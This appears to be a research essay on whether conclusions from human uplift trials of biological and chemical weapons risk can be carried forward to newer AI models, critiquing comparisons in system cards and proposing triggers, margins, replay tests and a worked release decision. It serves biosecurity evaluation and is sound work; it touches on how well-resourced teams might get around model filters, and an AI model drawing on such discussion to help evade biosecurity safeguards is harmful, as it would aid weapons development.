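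These studies have limits. If all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places about a fifth of the time. Every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The estimate of working days is only a judgement. Still, several groups found the model stronger, which the three scores in the table did not show.

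Mythos 5 did stand out on the automated tests for *novel* weapons. It had the highest median score in every version of the AAV test and beat all earlier models at ranking the best RNA sequences. A developer that used those two tests for a CB-2 comparison would have known that Mythos 5 needed a closer look, so the result shows the risk of relying on the wrong tests.

In Anthropic's own apps, requests caught by the new biology filters on Fable 5, the general version, went to the latest Opus model, which was then Opus 4.8. For outside developers using Anthropic's API, these requests were blocked by default.

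This fallback also relied on the conclusion about Opus 4.8, because it sent questions that Anthropic thought too risky for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which had no human trial of its own. That was reasonable if Opus 4.8 was much weaker, and Opus 4.8 still had filters against known weapons. But a mistake in the original comparison would have weakened the protection on both models.

### Sonnet 5 and a conclusion repeated twice

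When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it already had evidence from human studies of two models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and weaker than Mythos 5, so rated it without running human studies on it and repeated the CB-2 conclusion from Opus 4.8. That conclusion had also been carried forward, so its human evidence came from the Mythos Preview work done before April.

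Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on some tests. On the AAV test, one of only two automated tests for CB-2, it outperformed both Opus models in the comparison, except in several cases where models trained their own predictor on supplied data. It also scored 0.79 on the first long virology task, against the 0.77 that Anthropic first published for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had explained at some length why two higher scores for Opus 4.8 did not matter, but it called the two models comparable without giving a similar explanation for Sonnet 5's better AAV results.

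"Comparable" is a weaker claim than "no higher", and the difference grows when a developer makes the comparison twice. If Opus 4.8 was well below Mythos Preview, the model people had used, Sonnet 5 could be a little above Opus 4.8 and still be safely below Mythos Preview. To establish that Sonnet 5 was below Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to compare the two directly. Its description of the AAV result compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, the Opus models and Mythos 5, but not with Mythos Preview.

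Mythos 5 would have been a better reference for CB-2. It was ahead of Sonnet 5 on the AAV test and at predicting RNA sequences, and its human evidence was only three weeks old. Anthropic did use Mythos 5 as the reference for research automation in the same system card. It reported that Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of that skill, and that its analysis of Mythos 5 therefore set a bound for Sonnet 5.

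The drawback is that a comparison with Mythos 5 would have supported a less reassuring conclusion. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 close to the CB-2 threshold and likely to help expert teams, so a model that scores below Mythos 5 could be far below the threshold or only just below it. The comparison with Opus 4.8 gave a clearer verdict but relied on a longer chain of comparisons. Anthropic did not explain why it chose Opus 4.8, so there is no basis for saying that it did so to get the clearer verdict.

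Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on the first long virology task, compared with 0.82 for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic did not take the lower score as evidence that Sonnet 5 was less dangerous. Some of the gap came from answers that skipped small steps in the rubric. Request limits on outside databases also made three subtasks impossible, which affected 3.33% of the trials. If every affected trial scored zero and would otherwise have scored full marks, correcting for this would add about 0.03, enough to close the gap.

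There is also some direct evidence that Sonnet 5 shared a weakness of the earlier models. On the AAV test, it did much worse when it could train a predictor on potentially misleading data, and Anthropic concluded that it did not yet show good scientific judgement in such cases. Mythos Preview had fallen short of CB-2 partly because of poor judgement. Given this shared weakness and Sonnet 5's lower general ability, the conclusion is probably right, even though the argument for it was loose.

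On chemical weapons, Anthropic reported no dedicated red-teaming of Sonnet 5 and did not repeat its claim that earlier findings set a bound. It mentioned only its monitoring and filters. The system card therefore doesn't show that Anthropic relied on the earlier chemical findings.

### Opus 5 and a reference model with equal scores

The bridging argument is hardest to defend for Opus 5. Anthropic found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. It scored higher on the first long virology task and on the virology questions, and matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of the AAV test. It was modestly better at the basic RNA task, but slightly behind on most measures when the models could build on earlier attempts.

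Opus 5 scored higher than the reference model, Mythos 5, on several relevant tests, including both CB-2 tests. Under the strict rule, the earlier trial's conclusion could therefore not be carried forward to Opus 5. Anthropic nevertheless ran no human studies. It concluded from other evidence about how Opus 5 worked that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model for this purpose.

That evidence concerned long projects, in which Opus 5 tended to spend too much time checking its own work. In several cases it ran out of time while repairing a checking system it had built before it had any results. It also focused too much on marginal improvements. Anthropic described in detail one experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out a protein-design project on its own. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical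 related protein.

Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

Three runs give very little evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one run succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. The Opus 5 runs also used an early snapshot, and the final model might behave differently. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not done these experiments at scale, and it drew on other observations of the same behaviour.

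A more basic problem is that the model worked alone, while CB-2 concerns what a well-resourced team can do with a model. If an agent spends eight hours checking its own work, a person can tell it to stop and submit the designs. The weakness that ruined the experiment might delay a team by only a few minutes. It might also persist however much the team intervened, but only a study with people could show which is true.

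In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi gives another reason to think the model is weaker on biological threats: Anthropic avoided some of the relevant training. That could produce a real difference that general benchmarks miss. But Opus 5's high scores on the biology tests are some evidence against this, and a team of trained biologists could supply some of the missing knowledge.

Later scores support treating the two models as equals on at least one test. In July, Opus 5 led Mythos 5 on the virology questions by 0.59 to 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test software for its September release, Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic did not consider these shifts meaningful. If a software update can reverse the order, the test cannot show which model is stronger.

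Anthropic dealt with research automation differently. It again found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5, but responded by assessing Opus 5 directly, drawing on extensive use by its own staff. The difference is understandable, because an AI company can collect evidence from its staff much more easily than from biologists. Still, although the models scored similarly in both areas, Anthropic took a fresh look at how people worked with the model only in research automation.

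The inference also mattered more for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, without the extra biology filters it had added to Fable 5. Its own practice suggests it would have added those filters if it had judged Opus 5 to be as capable as Mythos 5. So the result of a trial might well have changed the safeguards.

### Mythos 5.1 and fresh evidence for a modest gain

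Five weeks later, Anthropic did gather human evidence for Mythos 5.1, a model only modestly stronger than its predecessors, because it considered automated tests necessary but not sufficient for models of this class. Anthropic listed uplift trials among its methods, but the results it described came from red-teaming and a second round of the rice exercise. It did not separately report any trial's groups or scores.

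Experts did not find Mythos 5.1 more helpful than Mythos 5, despite its slightly higher scores. Biology red-teamers who had evaluated both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or lower. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it level with Mythos 5, and the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it told them nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search. Because the three chemistry experts disagreed so much, their average rating is weak evidence about any small difference between the models.

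The second rice exercise ended slightly differently. The two specialist teams narrowly outscored the three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist plan beat one of the specialist plans on every measure. Together, the two rounds fit the view that the model largely makes up for missing expertise, and that the exact order of the teams depends on who took part.

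These results would need careful handling if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 as a reference model. Participants generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic suspected had more pronounced weaknesses than the final model, and it wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence. People may therefore have received less help in the studies than the final model could give. If so, clearing a later model by comparison with Mythos 5.1 would repeat that error.

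Anthropic kept the extra biology filters for Mythos 5.1, although it again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. This is a sensible way to carry an earlier assessment forward when the evidence is uncertain. If Mythos 5.1 was weaker than Mythos 5, the filters blocked some legitimate research unnecessarily.

### How much the safeguards reduced the reliance on old trials

For known weapons, very little depended on any earlier trial, because Anthropic applied its CB-1 protections to all the later models in the table. The protections were in place even if the comparison with Mythos Preview was wrong about CB-1. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists these protections as classifiers that monitor requests in real time, controls on who can be exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who find weaknesses, threat monitoring, rapid responses to successful attacks, and security against theft of the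 model.

Uplift trials have informed release decisions since at least 2025, when Anthropic ran bioweapons acquisition trials on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Those trials therefore could not be used to clear a successor such as Opus 4.1.

Critics of the bridging argument should give Anthropic credit for assuming the worst when it skipped a trial, which is very different from skipping one and removing its filters. The CB-1 safeguards also give some protection against novel weapons, because a team working on one would have to ask many of the same kinds of questions.

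That protection is weakest against the well-resourced teams CB-2 is about, which have more time and skill to get around filters than a novice does. Filters are also useless once somebody has stolen the model. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, but it did not believe that such actors were making this a priority. If one did steal Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, the only remaining protection would be the model's own limitations, and Anthropic had not run a biological uplift trial on any of the three to test them.

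## Deciding when a new trial is needed

After comparing scores and conditions of use, a developer can reuse the old trial's conclusions, reuse them with a published margin for error, collect cheaper evidence from people, or run a new trial.

A developer can reasonably reuse a trial's conclusion as it stands if the new model scores clearly below the reference model on the tests closest to the trial's task, the release doesn't make help easier to get, and the trial's result left a margin below the level of concern. If the scores are close, the developer should publish its allowance for error and check that the trial's upper bound plus this allowance is still below the level of concern. If it can't quantify an important difference, such as a new tool, it needs evidence from people using the new model. It needs a new trial if that evidence suggests more extra help than the margin allows, or if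 the old trial didn't rule out uplift at the level of concern.

### Triggers for a closer look

Each trigger below calls for a check, which may lead to a full trial. The last column distinguishes published proposals from inference.

| Trigger | What to do first | Source or inference |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score on a relevant test | Repeat the test, then study that skill with people if the rise persists | The EU Code's condition on scores. Vaccaro and colleagues would run a trial when *predicted* uplift passes a limit |
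| Saturated tests | Run both models on a harder test | METR describes the problem. The response is inference |
| New tools or longer reasoning | Measure the gain, or leave the feature out | Vaccaro and colleagues list these as factors that raise uplift. Using them as a trigger is inference |
| A changed threshold | Reanalyse the old data under the new definition | Inference. Gupta and colleagues expect thresholds to need recalibration |
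| A trial more than six months old | Check whether people now get more from the reference model | METR proposes trials about twice a year. Treating six months as a deadline for a check is inference |
| A long chain of comparisons | Compare directly with the model people used | Inference, since small tolerated increases add up |

Checking for saturation means looking beyond the total score, which can hide gains on the hardest questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer give any information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. The reference model gets all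 the easy ones and five of the hard ones right. The new model misses five easy questions but gets ten hard ones right. Both score 85, but the new model does twice as well on the hard questions, which are the ones that still matter.

New tools can make a new trial necessary long after a model's release, even if the developer has done nothing. METR notes that other companies may take months to build tools and techniques that make a model more useful. A developer therefore has to track what others build on its model as well as what it releases itself.

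When a threshold changes, a developer often doesn't need to test new participants. If it lowers its level of concern from 10% of a scale to 5%, it can check the old confidence interval against the new level. But if the threshold changes from helping novices to replacing experts, the developer needs a new trial because the old one studied the wrong people.

A trial in one domain also provides little evidence about another. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift from Amazon's pre-release model for radiological weapons but not for biological ones, so a developer with only a biology trial has no conclusion about radiological risk to carry forward.

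### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The best evidence on how trial conclusions age comes from software development. METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that in this trial, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

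Neither of the later results is statistically significant by itself, but the change from the earlier result might be. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a new ratio 0.69 times the old one, with a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.95.

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mostly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks these effects probably made the measured speedup smaller than the real one. It believes AI helps developers more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

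So a finding that AI slowed these developers down had probably stopped being true within a year. Better models, new agentic tools and more practice could all have contributed, and the trials can't separate their effects. This limitation matters less for a bridging argument, because any of the three would make an old null result misleading.

A survey, METR (2026), gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts the size of these figures. Its own staff, who know how far people's impressions can differ from measured results, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

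Programmers probably take up new AI tools faster than most people, so the results of trials on them may go out of date unusually fast. I would require an AI developer to recheck a biology trial after six months, but I wouldn't treat its age alone as proof that it has expired. Biology trials also avoid part of METR's problem because researchers assign the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. They can still refuse to join a control group, and this may become more common.

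### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose has the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one unit. Such models normally also include a constant. The researchers would estimate all these numbers from past trials. They intend the regression for minor new versions and suggest a different set of benchmarks for each kind of risk.

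The difficulty is that each trial of a model supplies only one value of U. Take three invented trials:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.9 |

The equations U = 0.1 + 3BM₁ and U = −0.2 + 3BM₂ both fit all three perfectly. A new model scores 0.50 on the first benchmark and 0.80 on the second, so the first equation predicts an uplift of 1.6 and the second predicts 2.2. If the level of concern is 2, the model falls below it under the first equation but above it under the second, and the trials give no reason to prefer either equation.

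Real scores never line up this neatly, but the scores of one developer's models tend to rise together, which causes the same problem. The developer needs to run trials on more models, particularly ones that are good at some skills and poor at others. Adding participants to each trial would not solve the problem.

Prediction beyond the tested models is weak even with a single benchmark. Anthropic's virus trials gave ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and the three models scored 0.41, 0.45 and 0.524 on its creative biology test. A straight line through the first two predicts 2.7 for Opus 4.5, far above the measured 1.97. A line fitted to all three predicts 2.4 for Opus 4.6, which scored 0.603, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −3.3 to 8.2, even though a ratio can't be negative. The interval is wide because three points give almost no information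 about how far a model can fall from the line, and because Opus 4.6 scored above the range used to fit it.

If a developer compared the upper end of this interval with its level of concern, it would run a trial every time, which is right when it has so little data. The regression would become useful with perhaps a few dozen results from comparable trials. The obvious way to get these results is to test several models in each trial, because the participants, task and conditions are the same for every model.

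### A small trial against a model people already have

A developer can also give some people the new model and others an existing one, and compare their work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial like this, comparing Beam with Kimi K3, which was already available. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

Automated tests had given mixed results. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on text-only virology questions (52.0% against 50.5%) and on questions about dangerous human pathogens (61% against 60%). Kimi K3 was about ten points ahead on two tests of general biology and well ahead on evading DNA order screening. Under a strict rule that Beam may not score higher than Kimi K3 on any test, Reflection AI could not have cleared Beam on these scores, so it made sense to look at what people could do with AI help.

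Twenty people without a science background took part, ten with each model, and nobody was told which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already done. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages.

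The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nearly all of the gap came from one person. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 mean would be about 1.1.

Even if the models were equally helpful, the highest scorer would have been a Kimi K3 user half the time. If one in ten people could get a score like 56 with Beam, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, that a single submission can substantially change a group's average, and that the trial covered only one pathogen and no laboratory work.

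The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure uplift. Uplift over the internet is

(Beam ÷ Kimi K3) × (Kimi K3 ÷ internet only),

where each term is how well people do, and the trial only gives information about the first ratio. If Kimi K3 doubled what people can do and Beam were equally helpful, Beam would double it too, and a comparison of the two would show no difference. At most, the trial is weak evidence that Beam adds little risk while Kimi K3 is available. Reflection AI draws that conclusion, but it also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The design can't support the second claim, and the person who scored 56 is some reason to doubt it.

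Refusals may also have affected the result. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection AI describes the trial's model as a pre-launch checkpoint and does not mention removing its refusals. If refusals held the Beam group back, the result would not apply to a downloaded copy that someone had trained not to refuse.

This design is more useful for a bridging argument if the existing model has already been through a proper trial. The second ratio then comes from that trial, as long as the task, the time allowed and the kind of participants are the same. The design also needs more people. With ten per group, a developer has an 80% chance of showing that two equally helpful models differ by less than a given margin only if that margin is at least 1.1 standard deviations of the participants' scores, which is very wide. Fifty per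 group would halve that margin. The median study covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants. Grading matters too. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues had each plan evaluated four to six times and brought in an extra expert when graders disagreed strongly.

### Putting old questions to the new model

A developer with the transcripts of its old trial can put the participants' questions to the new model. When Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the 2025 laboratory trial, they studied how participants selected DNA pieces because success depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to get it right, and they could verify each person's choice in the laboratory notebooks. The same three criteria would work well for choosing which questions to replay.

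The developer should include the conversation up to each question and hide from the graders which model wrote each answer. It should also run the reference model again, since a model that gave a wrong answer once may get it right the next time. Some questions should be ones the reference model originally answered well, because if all of them are its past failures, even an equally good model will tend to look better.

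A replay can quickly overturn an old null result, but it is much less able to show that a model is safe. A participant would ask a different next question after a better answer, but the transcript contains only the questions that followed the old one. People may also ask a better model for things they would never have tried with the old model. A replay also can't show whether participants would follow the advice or be able to do the hands-on work. Even if the new model repeats the old mistakes, the developer still needs the comparison of scores.

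### Releasing a model before the trial is finished

METR proposes a regular series of in-depth trials, about two a year at first, to check whether the cheaper tests used between trials are still accurate. Each trial could cover several models. If developers needed evidence constantly, researchers could keep recruiting participants and add new models as they came out.

The shortage of people who can run a new trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench questions. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there.

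If a trial runs only after release, a model could give dangerous help for months before the trial detects it. METR accepts this risk and limits its proposal to releases that are reasonably reversible, where misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the stakes are tolerable. A company that hosts its model can tighten its filters after a bad result, but only if it has already built them, which can take months. An open-weight developer can't do this, so it needs evidence from human participants before release, and a trial of 20 people is very little evidence for a decision it can't undo.

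### A worked decision

Suppose a developer ran a trial eight months ago in which 40 people used the reference model and 40 had only the internet. Both groups wrote laboratory plans, which were scored out of 100. The model group averaged 46 and the internet group 34, so the uplift was 12 points. With a standard deviation of 16 in each group, the standard error is 16 × √(2/40) = 3.6, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 12 + 1.645 × 3.6 = 17.9. This is 12.1 points below the 30-point level of concern the developer had set in advance.

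The new model is smaller and cheaper, and the developer will host it. It also wants to add an agent that can search the web and run biological software, which nobody had in the trial. It sets a margin for each test and then runs both models without the agent:

| Test | Reference | New | Upper bound on the difference | Largest increase allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol troubleshooting | 0.68 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0 | Pass |
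| Virology questions | 0.55 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.03 | Not shown |
| Sequence design | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 0 | Saturated |

Two tests need follow-up. On a second, equally large set of virology questions, the new model scores 0.53 and the reference model 0.56. Over both sets, the average difference is −0.01 with an upper bound of +0.02, so the new model passes. On a harder sequence design test, the new model scores 0.44 and the reference model 0.52. The upper bound on the difference is −0.01, so the new model passes this test too.

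The developer then has to subtract two allowances from its margin of 12.1 points. The first is six points, because it assumes that scores can miss up to three points of uplift for each model. The second is three points for users' eight extra months of practice, a guess based on how much better frequent AI users did in the old trial. That leaves 3.1 points. Without the agent, the developer can reuse the trial, as long as it publishes both allowances so that others can challenge them.

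With the agent, the new model's troubleshooting score rises from 0.60 to 0.72, above the reference model's 0.68. The developer also replays 50 questions on which bad advice had led participants to fail. The reference model answers 12 correctly, while the new model answers 14 without the agent and 31 with it. Nobody knows how many points of uplift this improvement would add, but it would be unsafe to assume fewer than 3.1.

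So the developer releases the model without the agent, keeps its existing filters, and starts a new trial with three groups: the new model with the agent, the reference model, and the internet only. It thinks the true uplift with the agent could be as high as 22 points. To have an 80% chance of showing that an uplift of 22 is below 30, it needs

2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 16² / (30 − 22)² ≈ 50

people in each group, or 150 in all. If the upper bound comes out below 30, it can add the agent. If it doesn't, the agent stays off or goes out only with safeguards that the developer would trust for a dangerous model.

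If the developer had planned to publish the weights, it could not have split the release this way. Anyone could connect a downloaded model to the same software within days, so the whole release would have to wait for the trial.
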